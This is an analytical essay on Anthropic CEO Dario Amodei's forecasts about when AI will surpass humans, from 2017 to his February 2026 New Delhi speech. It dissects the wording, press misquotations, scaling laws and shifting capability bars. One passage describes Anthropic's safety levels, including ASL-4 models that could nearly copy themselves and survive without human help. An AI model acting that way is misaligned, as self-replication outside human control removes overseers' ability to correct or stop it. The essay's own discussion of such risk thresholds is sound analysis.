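# Dario Amodei's February 2026 New Delhi forecast and his earlier predictions about powerful AI

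## What Amodei said in New Delhi, and how to compare forecasts

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. He studied physics and earned a doctorate in biophysics. He told the Indian investor and podcaster Nikhil Kamath that he turned to AI when he began to despair that biology was too complicated for people to understand (interview transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). He worked at Baidu and Google, then led research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues to start Anthropic. Since 2017 he has made public forecasts about when AI will match or pass humans at intellectual work, including one on 19 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

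The summit was the fourth in a series of international meetings on AI, after Bletchley Park, in England, in 2023 and then Seoul and Paris. According to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), the New Delhi meeting shifted the focus from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits around the world. Amodei spoke in the inaugural session, whose programme also included the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, according to NDTV (2026). Anthropic had opened an office in Bengaluru three days earlier, so he was addressing prospective customers as well as governments.

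### The wording of the forecast

Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), a transcript with a summary, lists the speech at 769 words and 314 seconds. Most of the speech is about India: the new office, the partnerships, testing Claude in regional languages, and studying AI's effect on jobs. The forecast takes up two sentences near the start. Amodei spoke of "only a small number of years for AI models surpassing" the cognitive abilities of "most humans for most things". He then said we are "increasingly close" to what he has called a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He meant a group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that would be "more capable than most humans at most things" and work together at superhuman speed.

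The first sentence is slightly ungrammatical, so "years until AI models surpass" is an interpretation, though it is hard to think of another. The wording is fairly secure. Transcripts of two broadcasters' videos, CNBC-TV18's *We Have Spent 3 Decades Building Business In India* (2026) and ET Digital's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), agree with Digital Watch on the forecast. They differ mostly over names, which all three get wrong (Claude appears as "CLODS" in one place). Anthropic does not appear to have published its own text. Its post that week covers the Bengaluru office and the company's Indian partners.

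### What the press made of it

Reporters changed the sentence almost at once, and some of the changes matter. NDTV's news story came closest, changing only "surpassing" to "to surpass" inside the quotation marks. Outlook Business' *India Has Central Role to Play Amid Challenges Around AI's Potential Misuse* (2026) described the world as "only a few years away", a fair paraphrase. But it cut the speech in the wrong place and began the next quotation with "for most things", so Amodei seems to apply that phrase to his claim that the country of geniuses is close. Business Today's *AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence In ‘Few Years’* (2026) put quotation marks around "few years", a phrase he did not use.

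"A few years" means much the same as "a small number of years", so the change barely affects the timing. Digital Watch's summary, above the transcript, uses "soon", which is less precise because it could mean anything from months to a decade.

The changes to the level of ability are more serious. A model that does better than six people in ten has surpassed most humans, but the Business Today headline used the phrase "human intelligence", which also includes the abilities of the best specialists alive. A longer article in Business Today (2026) also dropped "most" before "humans" and wrote of systems "outperforming humans across most tasks". Rediff's *Anthropic CEO Highlights India's Key Role in AI Governance* (2026) went further and referred to "superhuman cognitive capabilities", though in the speech Amodei used "superhuman" only to describe the speed at which the agents coordinate.

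Some of the same coverage made him sound less sure. Amodei said "there are only a small number of years", but the longer Business Today article has "may be only years away", and ET Digital's title has "may surpass". OECD's *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities*, an AI-written entry in that organisation's monitor of AI incidents, attributes to him a 10–25% estimate of catastrophic harm, although the speech contains no probabilities. Anyone who tracked Amodei's views through headlines would mistake editors' changes for shifts in his views.

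### The argument from the exponential

Amodei gave one reason for the forecast. He said AI had improved exponentially for a decade, which he likened to Moore's law, and he thought it was already far along the curve. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each period, so each increase is larger than the last. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes growth of this kind.

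The comparison rests on the scaling laws, the observation that AI models improve predictably as their makers increase computing power, data and model size. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that training relatively simple algorithms with more computation and data produces systems that are better at all kinds of cognitive tasks. He says he became convinced of this in 2019, with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. He told Kamath that the process is like a chemical reaction whose ingredients are data, computing power and model size. The reaction stops if one ingredient runs short, but if they are combined in proportion, "what you get out is intelligence".

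Researchers measure something narrower, a language model's error in predicting text it has not seen. This error falls by a roughly constant fraction each time they multiply the computing power used in training by ten. In symbols, the error is proportional to C^(−b), where C is the computing power and b is a small positive number. If b is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by another 11%. Steady improvement therefore takes ever larger increases in computing power. Progress has looked steady over the years in good part because companies kept multiplying the resources they used.

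The exponential is a good reason to expect further improvement, but a much weaker reason to expect a particular level of ability in a particular year. In New Delhi, Amodei did not explain the steps from the trend to a date. Engineers can count transistors, but intelligence has no agreed unit, so nobody can identify the point on the curve that corresponds to "most humans for most things." Models with lower prediction error have generally been better at translating and writing code, but no scaling law gives the error at which a model could do an accountant's job. The curve also continues only as long as companies can keep adding every ingredient, including chips and money.

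Six days before the speech, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the exponential had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That is a large error for a forecast that looks only a small number of years ahead, though it would be modest over a decade.

### The parts of a forecast

Similarity in wording doesn't show whether two forecasts predict the same thing, so comparing them requires breaking each one into its separate claims.

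The capability bar is the level of ability that a forecast says AI will reach. In New Delhi, Amodei set it at "most humans for most things", with the word "cognitive" limiting it to mental work. That wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Most people cannot write software or translate Tamil into French, so even a mediocre model surpasses most humans at both. The bar is much higher if the model is compared with people who do these things for a living. "Things" is equally vague, since it covers both answering a question about tax law and running a tax practice for a month.

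The country of geniuses makes it even harder to tell how high the bar is. When Amodei defined the idea in October 2024, he used a Nobel Prize winner as the standard. In New Delhi he described it in almost the same words he had just used for the lower bar, but someone who is better than most people at most things is a capable generalist, not a genius. Strictly read, the small number of years applies only to the lower bar. He said only that the geniuses are increasingly close, which could be true however far off they are.

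Forecasts also differ in how they state timing. A forecaster can name a calendar date or give a lead time, the number of years from the forecast to the arrival. Adding the lead time to the date of the forecast gives an implied date, which can be compared with those of forecasts made in other years. A speaker who says "in three years" in 2023 and again in 2026 has moved the predicted arrival from 2026 to 2029. Amodei's phrase in New Delhi sets no upper limit. If a small number means two to five years, the implied date falls between February 2028 and February 2031. That range is a guess based on ordinary English, though, and he could name 2032 without contradicting himself.

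A forecaster's confidence matters as much as the date. Two people who give an event a 90% and a 50% chance of happening by 2028 disagree, and they ought to prepare differently. Amodei gave no probability. He introduced the passage as "my fundamental view", which marks it as opinion, and then stated it flatly. Readers can't tell from the sentence whether he would have put the odds at 60% or 95%.

A forecast may also be conditional, for example on continued investment or an uninterrupted supply of chips. Amodei stated no conditions, although his reasoning depends on the exponential trend continuing.

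At the same summit, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a forecast with a date and an explicit proviso, which Amodei's lacks. He said that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could sit inside data centers than outside them, "if we are right", according to The Core's *Superintelligence To Diffusion Gap* (2026). His measure is arguably worse than Amodei's, since nobody knows how to add up the world's intellectual capacity, and the date is of little use if no one can tell whether the forecast has come true. Amodei named no test either, such as an exam, a benchmark, or a job that AI would have to do unaided. It is hard to say what observation before the 2030s would show his New Delhi forecast to be wrong.

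The remaining distinction is between forecasts about the technology and forecasts about its effects. Whether AI will be able to do most mental work depends on how well models do the tasks they are given, while growth and unemployment also depend on what managers, regulators and customers do. Amodei's New Delhi sentence is a forecast about the technology, and he drew this distinction himself later that morning.

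### His other remarks in India that week

Amodei spoke on stage with Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the software company Infosys and architect of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. The moderator, lawyer Rahul Matthan, asked why Amodei now thought that a country of geniuses might arrive and still take a long time to affect society. According to Digital Watch's transcript, *Fireside Conversation* (2026), Amodei answered that there is a "duality" between what the technology can do and how long it takes to spread. He said models were already very good at software engineering and increasingly good at biomedical innovation, and added, "We're not there yet, but we're on this very fast exponential." He thought that even if the technology stopped improving, its economic impact could be much greater than it had been so far, because companies take time to adopt it.

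This spread is usually called diffusion. Because it can be slow, a sluggish economy does not refute a forecast about AI's capability, but slow adoption does not excuse the forecast if AI has failed to reach the predicted level by the predicted date.

The numbers Amodei gave in that conversation were about economic growth. He had wondered whether AI could bring growth of 10% a year to the developed world, and he now wondered whether India might manage 20 or 25%. He said that both sounded absurd. An economy doubles in a little over seven years at 10% growth and in a little over three at 25%. Nilekani replied that he would be happy with 10%. Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026) made "huge upside for economic growth" its headline. Amodei said "I wonder" rather than making a prediction, and he gave no date for any of these figures.

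Amodei gave no firmer date for powerful AI in his better-documented appearances elsewhere in India. He had spoken on 16 February at Anthropic's Builder Summit in Bengaluru, an event for software developers. Reuters' *Anthropic's revenue run-rate doubled in India in 4 months, says CEO Amodei* (2026) led with the company's sales. The Week's *Entrepreneurial energy and technical acumen is unique in India* (2026) is mostly about Indian applications of Claude and includes nothing from him on when AI might overtake people.

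The interview with Kamath, recorded in Bengaluru during the same visit and released on 24 February, has the most urgent language. Amodei said he was surprised that society had not noticed when we are "so close to these models reaching the level of human intelligence". He compared the situation to a tsunami that people can see on the horizon but explain away as a trick of the light. He gave no number of years, but he introduced another threshold, the level of human intelligence, which is very close to the wording of Business Today's headline. That headline misreported the speech, but Amodei moves between these phrases himself, so anyone checking his forecast has to choose which phrase to hold him to.

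Amodei called the country of geniuses "purely virtual". Kamath also asked him whether AI would go further in the long run and be better than most humans at basically everything, including robotics and the human touch. Amodei thought this "possible, maybe even likely". His answer gives some indication of his confidence, which the speech did not, but it concerns a much higher bar and has no date. He was no more specific about software. He said AI models would take over coding first and that the broader work of software engineering would take longer, though he expected them to do that end to end as well.

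## His forecasts from 2017 to 2024

In July 2017 Amodei was a research scientist at OpenAI, then a nonprofit with about 55 staff. He told Robert Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that AGI "definitely will eventually happen". That forecast has no date, so it can never turn out late. He used the term AGI freely then and preferred it to "superintelligence", because nobody knew whether a machine would go well past the human level. He said that a lot of the talk about what AGI would do to the world was speculation.

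The dates came later, but the argument behind them goes back to about the same time.

### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei says he wrote a memo in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He summarised it for Patel in *Dario Amodei* in February 2026 and said he still believed it. The hypothesis is that clever techniques matter very little. In 2017 some researchers were treating reasoning, robotics and game-playing as separate problems, but Amodei thought progress on all of them depended on the same few inputs, and he recalled listing seven.

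The first is raw computing power, the second is the quantity of data, and the third is the quality of data, by which he mostly meant breadth. The fourth is training time. The fifth is an objective function, the score a model is trained to improve, which has to stay useful however large the model gets. Predicting the next word works because text always contains subtler patterns that the model hasn't yet learned. Reaching a goal also works, as in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to a reward. The sixth and seventh, normalisation and conditioning, keep the numbers inside a large network in a stable range so that training doesn't break down.

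Amodei saw why broad training data matters in OpenAI's first language models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. For GPT-2, the company gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Amodei noticed that the new model could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, which amounted to a rough version of linear regression on a problem it hadn't been trained on.

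Amodei told Patel in the August 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* that he had arrived at the hypothesis by experimenting. In his first AI job, at Baidu, he was building the best speech recognition system he could with plenty of data and chips. When he tried obvious changes, such as adding layers to the network or training it for longer, the results improved in a regular way. At first he thought this was peculiar to speech recognition. Then he saw the same pattern in the video game Dota, and in robotics, where other people took the shortage of data as evidence that scaling didn't work. After GPT-1, he believed the hypothesis applied to language too, because a model that had learned only to predict text could do quite different tasks after a little extra training.

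Amodei's recollections of this period are not entirely consistent. He says GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the memo, but OpenAI released it in 2018. He may mean results he saw inside the company, since he told Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that he first saw them in 2017. He also told Fridman that he "really got conviction" somewhere between 2014 and 2017, but in his 2026 conversation with Patel he put the odds in 2019 at about 50/50. Both could be true if he was sure by 2017 that models would keep improving, but two years later was only half sure that the improvement would lead to powerful AI. However, he never specified what outcome the 50% referred to, and he gave the number seven years later, when models had already improved greatly.

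He also admits to having underestimated AI at times. When he first worked with GPT-3, in 2020, he thought it had more or less grasped the essence of language, and he wondered whether making models bigger was still the best use of computing power. It remained the best use for several more years. In 2021 and 2022, the models improved while the public ignored them, and he wondered whether he had been right about the technology but wrong about its economic value.

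The memo gives no date, and the trend alone isn't enough to work one out, as with the exponential he cited in New Delhi. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that a model's average error in predicting text is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but that specific abilities, such as arithmetic or programming, are very hard to foresee, like the weather on a particular day. A model's chance of giving the right answer to a sum may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand well before it ever gets the sum right, which gives some early warning if somebody is measuring that ability.

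### August 2023: an hour's conversation

Patel asked him in that interview when he expected something "kind of human level". Amodei said it depended on the threshold. The threshold he chose was that a person could talk to the model for an hour or so and find it "basically like a generally well educated human". He thought this "could happen in two or three years", which implies a date between August 2025 and August 2026.

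Patel compared that capability bar to the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether people exchanging messages with it can tell it from a human. Amodei's wording is a little looser, since the person doesn't have to be fooled into thinking the machine is human. But an hour was a long conversation for the chatbots of 2023, which Amodei said were built to answer one or a few questions and had no store of past experience to draw on. Claude seemed to him "like an intern in most areas", though in a few it might be better than anyone at Anthropic. Models were only beginning to prove simple theorems, made silly mistakes, and had trouble correcting themselves over a long task.

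He limited the forecast, saying that a model that passed for an educated person might not endanger humanity's survival, be able to take over most AI research, or seriously change the economy. Patel wondered why a machine that could pass for an educated person couldn't do an educated person's job.

Amodei gave him two reasons. The first was that AI research depends heavily on perhaps a thousand experts, and a helper who is better than the average human at every task does little to speed them up. The second was what he called friction. A company may have a chatbot that could in principle handle its customer service, but fitting it into the way the staff work still takes time. This is an early version of the argument about diffusion that he made in New Delhi.

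A few minutes earlier he had been bolder. He listed several thresholds, including misuse for weapons, AI taking over research from humans, and AI doing economically what the average human does, and said he suspected "they will all come within a few years". He could have meant within a few years of 2023 or within a few years of one another. If he meant the first, he expected AI to be doing the average person's work by about 2027 or 2028. When Patel pressed him on timing, he was less definite, saying that things got murky after the conversational threshold and that the others might come at various times after it. Selective quotation can therefore make him look either cautious or bold in 2023.

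He said the main thing that would stop the forecast from coming true was a deliberate slowdown, if a company or the whole industry held back for safety or governments imposed restrictions. He thought technical obstacles were unlikely. Companies could run out of data or chips, or next-word prediction itself could be flawed. Programming at a very high level depends on getting a few rare words exactly right, and a model trained to predict all words might mainly get better at the common ones. He would suspect this flaw if a much bigger 2024 model turned out no better than its predecessor.

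He put no probability on his forecast about conversation, but in the same interview he gave a rough one for biological weapons. A week earlier he had told the US Senate that models might enable large-scale biological attacks in two to three years, and he told Patel that he wouldn't call this 100% likely and that it "could be 50-50." If "could happen in two or three years" meant about the same in both cases, the forecast about conversation also had a probability of about 50%, though he sounded more confident of it than that.

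In February 2026, about halfway through the window, Patel told Amodei that he had been right. Nobody had run a formal test, so this was only Patel's opinion, but it is hard to disagree with. By then nobody disputed that a chatbot could keep up an educated conversation, and the two men were discussing engineers at Anthropic who no longer wrote any code. Patel still felt "unsatisfied". He had assumed that a system that could do this could also automate large parts of white-collar work, and it hadn't. He still paid people to pick the best clips from a transcript, a job that involves only reading and writing. He said a model might do a seven-out-of-ten job, and he couldn't coach it to improve as he would an employee.

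Patel made that assumption himself, and Amodei had warned him against it. Still, neither of the reasons Patel heard in 2023 fully explains his complaint. Friction can't explain why a model that already has the transcript does a mediocre job. The model's level of skill partly explains it, but Patel was bothered most that the model didn't improve with practice. The 2023 bar doesn't include learning, and an hour is too short to find out whether someone learns on the job.

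### April and June 2024

The most widely repeated number from Amodei's spring 2024 interviews comes from Ezra Klein's introduction to an April episode of his *New York Times* podcast. Klein summarized Amodei as expecting the AI systems of science fiction in "two to five years", according to *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, a repost of the transcript. The dates Amodei gave in the conversation were for narrower developments.

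One forecast was about AI agents. Klein asked when he could tell an AI that his son was turning five and loved dragons, and have it plan the party, order the cake and send the invitations. Amodei said the difficulty was reliability. Such a job can easily take 20 or 30 steps, and small errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects its mistakes, it completes n steps with probability p^n. At 95% a step, it finishes a 30-step job about one time in five. At 99.9%, the figure Amodei mentioned, it finishes 97 times in a hundred. He guessed that agents needed between one and four more generations of models, with a new generation arriving every four to eight months. He put the total at "3 to 24 months or something like that", although multiplying his own numbers gives 4 to 32. His stated range implies a date between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2026.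 The corrected range extends to the end of 2026.

His other dates were for when AI models might become dangerous. Anthropic sorts its models into AI safety levels, or ASLs, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for viruses. A model reaches ASL-3 when it would substantially help someone misuse biology or carry out destructive cyberattacks. ASL-4, which the company was still defining, would cover models that greatly strengthen a hostile state, or that come close to being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Amodei thought ASL-3 "could easily happen this year or next year" and that ASL-4 could come anywhere from 2025 to 2028. In November he said he still would not be surprised to see ASL-3 in 2025, and would be very surprised if it took until 2030, according to *Dario Amodei Anthropic CEO on Claude AGI the Future of AI Humanity* (2024), an edited transcript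 of part of the Fridman interview.

Klein also asked why he disliked the term AGI. Amodei said that insisting on generality had been useful ten years earlier, when researchers built systems that could do nothing except find cats in pictures. He compared approaching AGI to driving to Chicago, which is a single point on the horizon from a distance, but on arrival you have to ask which neighbourhood and which street. Models were already general, better than people at some things and worse at others, and he saw no one moment when they would become intelligent. This view is reasonable but awkward for a forecaster, because a predicted date has to refer to a specific event. Later he said he didn't know whether predictions based on the exponential were right, and that his only evidence was that they appeared to have been correct for the last few years.

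Two months later he attached a date to a level of ability anyway. In a podcast episode that Norges Bank Investment Management released on 26 June 2024, Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, asked him how far away AGI was. In the machine transcript, *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), he again says that there won't be a single point, but that he sees "a good chance" of models that are "better than most humans at most things". He used almost the same phrase in New Delhi twenty months later.

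He based the date on how much he expected companies to spend on training. He said a leading model cost about $100 million to train, and some then in training cost more like $1 billion. He expected companies to reach $10 billion or $100 billion a model "in 2025, 2026, maybe 2027". If they did, and if algorithms and chips also kept improving, he thought there was a good chance that models would pass the bar by then. The dates are therefore primarily a forecast about investment, which someone who runs an AI company is well placed to make. The scaling laws connect that investment to the claim about ability. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier as an illustration, a thousandfold increase in computing power cuts a model's prediction error by about 29%. Whether that takes a model past most humans is a matter of judgement. In 2023 Amodei had told Patel that the last small gains might be the difference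 between a physics paper by Einstein and one by some other physicist, which is a reason to think they matter a lot.

Later in the Oslo conversation, Amodei applied a different standard to the same years. Asked about the benefits he expected around 2025 and 2026, he described a model as strong as a Nobel Prize-winning scientist, running in a million copies and working through the dozens of discoveries that he thinks biologists have yet to make. He said only that AI "capable of starting the process" could be ready by then. When Tangen pushed for a schedule, Amodei said that AI might be able to make such discoveries in two to three years and would be making them in five, and that regulators would have approved the results five years after that. He then said that he was pulling numbers out of a hat, and "I can't predict it."

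In one interview, then, he used roughly the same window for two capability bars that may be years apart.

### November 2024: the straight line

Fridman asked his question in November, a month after Amodei published his definition of powerful AI. Fridman listed the main parts of the definition, including intelligence beyond a Nobel Prize winner's and the ability to work alone for days or weeks, and asked for numbers.

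Amodei began by saying that he was "not at all confident". He complained that if he said 2026 or 2027, people would cut out the caveat and spend the next two years repeating those dates as his firm view. He reasoned that models had been at the level of a high school student two years before and an undergraduate the previous year, and were now starting to reach PhD level. Anyone who eyeballs that rate, he said, will think "we'll get there by 2026 or 2027". He called this method totally unscientific and didn't fully believe that progress would continue in a straight line. He thought a mild delay was most likely. Data might run out, companies might fail to build big enough clusters of chips, or something might happen to Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. He could still imagine worlds in which powerful AI doesn't arrive for a hundred years, though he said their number was falling fast.

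His best guess was therefore somewhat later than 2027, or at least later than the line implied, and he didn't say by how much. The episode opens with a clip of this answer, cropped as predicted. The clip keeps the hundred years but omits "not at all confident", the list of things that could go wrong, and the mild delay.

The comparison to school levels deserves some suspicion because the levels are not evenly spaced. A student needs about four years to go from the end of high school to a bachelor's degree and perhaps five or six more to earn a doctorate, but most people with doctorates never come near a Nobel Prize however long they work. Extrapolating from the first three levels is therefore a poor way to estimate the distance to the top. Amodei also did not always place the models at the same level. In June he told Tangen that current models were like early undergraduates or interns, but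 by November he was putting the undergraduate stage in 2023. Better models had come out in between, which explains why he rated the new ones higher, but not why he raised his rating of the older ones.

His one measurement that didn't depend on the ladder was the best score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems that researchers use to test models. It had risen from 3 or 4% at the start of 2024 to about 50% in October, and he expected it to reach roughly 90% within another year. Anyone could check that forecast, which wasn't true of most of what he said in 2024. But it concerns programming, where a model can test its code by running it, which is faster and cheaper than doing a biology experiment.

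### Powerful AI, property by property

The definition Fridman recited comes from Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, about what AI could do for health, poverty, government and work if all goes well. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. He put the question of timing aside, assumed powerful AI would arrive reasonably soon, and wrote about the five to ten years after that. He needed a definition to mark when those years begin, although he had earlier told Klein and Tangen that no one point on the curve is special.

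Amodei defines powerful AI by six properties. The best known is that it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. Such a model can prove unsolved theorems, write difficult software from scratch and write extremely good novels. No human meets this standard, because laureates win for work in one field and are often ordinary in the others. Some of these abilities are also easier to check than others, since a proof is either right or wrong, while critics would argue for years about whether a novel was extremely good.

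The model also has every means of working that a person at a computer has: text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can give people instructions and take theirs, order materials, direct experiments and make videos. Amodei added that it does all this more skillfully than the most capable humans in the world. People tend to quote the clause about Nobel Prize winners and forget this one, which may well be harder to satisfy because it covers practical work, for which there is much less text to learn from.

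It can also work by itself on an assigned task for hours, days or weeks, as a good employee would, and ask questions when it needs to. Klein's birthday party has 20 or 30 steps, while a project lasting weeks could involve thousands. No model will get every step right, so it has to be able to notice and fix its errors.

The model has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design new ones for itself. A model could be powerful AI while people still did all the manual work, because Amodei did not require a robot that can fold laundry or fix a pipe.

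The last two properties describe running many copies of the model at once. The chips that trained the model can then run millions of copies of it. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where it has to wait for the physical world or for slow software. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or work together like colleagues, perhaps with some groups trained for particular jobs. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in a day as ten million people, hence the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The number of copies depends on how many chips a company has, not on how clever the model is. Amodei told Fridman that clusters would be large enough to run millions of copies within two to three years, "whether we have these super powerful AIs or not".

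Amodei defined powerful AI by a list of properties, but he didn't say how to treat a model that has only some of them, such as one that proves new theorems but is clumsy with a spreadsheet. He had told Patel in 2023 that AI doesn't enter the human range at the same place or time for different tasks, so by his own account such uneven models are to be expected. The sensible reading is that powerful AI arrives only when a model has every property on the list, which makes "as early as 2026" a strong claim even as an earliest date.

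Amodei has since remembered the date as more definite than it was. In the 2026 interview with Patel, he recalled writing that "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", and called it a hunch that might be off by a year or two. In the essay, he gave 2026 as the earliest year he thought possible and didn't give a latest year. He repeated his definition of powerful AI unchanged in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

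### How far the bar rose between 2023 and 2024

People tend to label both the 2023 forecast and the 2024 essay "human-level AI by about 2026". The table compares their capability thresholds.

| | August 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | A generally well-educated person | A Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and the most capable people at computer-based work |
| Length of work | About an hour of talk | Tasks of hours, days or weeks |
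| Means of acting | Conversation | Everything a remote worker can use, plus robots and laboratory equipment |
| Number and speed | Not mentioned | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed |
| When | "Two or three years" (August 2025 to August 2026) | "As early as 2026", possibly much later |

A chatbot could easily pass the 2023 test and fail on the first three properties of powerful AI. The standard of comparison rises from a well educated person, one of tens of millions, to a Nobel laureate, one of about a dozen honoured each year. The task grows from an hour of answering someone's questions to several weeks of unsupervised work. Powerful AI is also, by definition, better than the best thousand people in AI research. Amodei said in 2023 that the research depends on those people, so a model that was better than the average human at everything would still do little for it.

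He may not have changed his mind very much. In 2023 he had already guessed that the higher thresholds would follow within a few years, but he called that part of the forecast murky and declined to date it. The October 2024 essay can be read as filling in that part, with 2026 as the earliest year. In August 2023 he had allowed two or three years for a model that could converse about as well as a person. Fourteen months later, his earliest date for the country of geniuses was only about fifteen months away.

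## 2025: the firmest dates and the case against them

In November 2024 Amodei told Fridman that he was "not at all confident" about 2026 or 2027. Ten weeks later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said he still wasn't certain AI could surpass people, but "that uncertainty is greatly reduced", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"*. He was "relatively confident" that over the next two or three years models would appear in workplaces as assistants and gradually become "better than us at almost everything".

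Two or three years from January 2025 implies a date between January 2027 and January 2028. The word "gradually" makes that date less firm, since the assistants could arrive on time and then take years to overtake everyone.

He was more hesitant in a passage of his *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei claims AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything"*. "I don't know if it'll be 2027," he said. He thought AI could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer", to become better than almost all humans at almost everything. After that, it would "eventually" become better than all humans at everything, even robotics. Windows Central's full headline includes robotics within the three years, which he didn't do. The article also says that, the year before, he had predicted AGI for 2026 or 2027. This repeats his answer to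 Fridman without the caveats, as he had feared would happen. The newspaper's own blurb for *Inside Anthropic's Race to Build a Smarter Claude and Human-Level AI* (2025) uses a lower standard, "human-level intelligence".

He also spoke to Andrew Ross Sorkin for CNBC's *Squawk Pod Reports from Davos* (2025). *Anthropic CEO makes AGI predictions*, a summary by Weights & Biases, which sells tools to AI developers, reports that he again gave a timeline of two to three years and sounded more confident than ever. He dismissed "AGI" as a marketing term and used the phrase "country of geniuses" instead.

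### "Most likely" in 2026 or 2027

Days later, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had fallen about 17%. Amodei was arguing that cheap Chinese models did not weaken the case for restricting chip exports to China, and he mentioned the date in passing.

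Amodei did explain why he expected fast progress. He illustrated the scaling laws with round numbers: a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. New ideas and better hardware also increase what each dollar buys. His team had estimated in 2020 that better algorithms alone raised efficiency by a factor of about 1.68 a year, and he now guessed that the total was about 4. In his illustration, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so a fourfold gain in efficiency adds 20 × log₁₀(4), or about 12 points a year, even if spending stays flat, and companies were spending much more.

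The third ingredient was reinforcement learning, which companies had begun using during 2024 to train models to reason at length before answering. The method worked best on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Amodei said that companies had spent so little on this stage that going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that they were rushing to spend hundreds of millions. This may be why he was more confident than when he spoke to Fridman in November, although OpenAI had already shown the method in September.

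None of this gives a date by itself. If you extend his illustrative line, it reaches 100% at $10 billion, not far from the "tens of billions" he thought necessary. But he made up the line's figures to explain a slope, and important coding tasks are a small part of "almost all things". The years seem to come from the supply of chips. He wrote that several American companies would "definitely" have the millions of chips required in 2026–2027, though he was less certain what the chips would produce. He had similarly told Tangen in June 2024 that companies would be spending $10 billion or more on a model by about 2026–2027.

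"Most likely" can also mean either that the chance of arrival in those two years is above 50% or only that no other two-year period is more likely. Someone who gave 2026–2027 a 35% chance and spread the rest over the following twenty years could truthfully write the same sentence. He didn't say which he meant, but it was probably the first, which is how most readers will take it.

Amodei had told Tangen that models might be better than "most humans at most things" within roughly the same years. He now also raised the level of ability he was predicting, to better than almost all humans at almost all things.

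### Paris and the outer limit

Governments and AI companies met in Paris in February 2025 for the AI Action Summit. Amodei thought the summit was a missed opportunity, and he warned in a statement Anthropic published that time was short. He wrote that AI would be like a new state full of highly intelligent people appearing on the world stage, "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)".

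"Possibly" is weaker than the "most likely" in the DeepSeek post a couple of weeks earlier. The parenthesis is much bolder. In November he could still imagine worlds where powerful AI took a hundred years. If "almost certainly" means at least 95%, he now gave it at most a 5% chance of arriving after 2030. Nothing that happens in 2027 can refute "possibly by 2027", but it would count heavily against him if powerful AI hadn't arrived by the end of 2030.

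At Davos a year later, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, recalled Amodei's Paris forecast without the hedge. According to *The Day After AGI* (2026), a transcript of the session, she said he had told the Paris audience "we'll have a model" that could do everything a human could, at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields, by 2026 or 2027. She may have been remembering something he said aloud there rather than his written statement.

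### From "could" to "we expect"

In March, Anthropic adopted as a company the forecasts that Amodei had until then made on his own. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had asked for advice on a national AI plan, and Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March with a submission saying that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In its web announcement of the submission, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed this to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*.

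In the essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but warned that it might take much longer. The submission keeps "could" and "as soon as", so it gives only an earliest date. The announcement drops both and narrows "2027" to "early 2027", which leaves a window of around half a year. Many people quote the announcement's "we expect" sentence as if Anthropic had sent it to the White House, but the government received the submission's weaker wording.

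The submission does make one prediction without hedging: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." The president's term ends in January 2029, so this forecast is later than the announcement's. The submission was meant to persuade. Anthropic was asking for tighter chip controls and for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and these requests are much more urgent if powerful AI is two years away than if it is ten.

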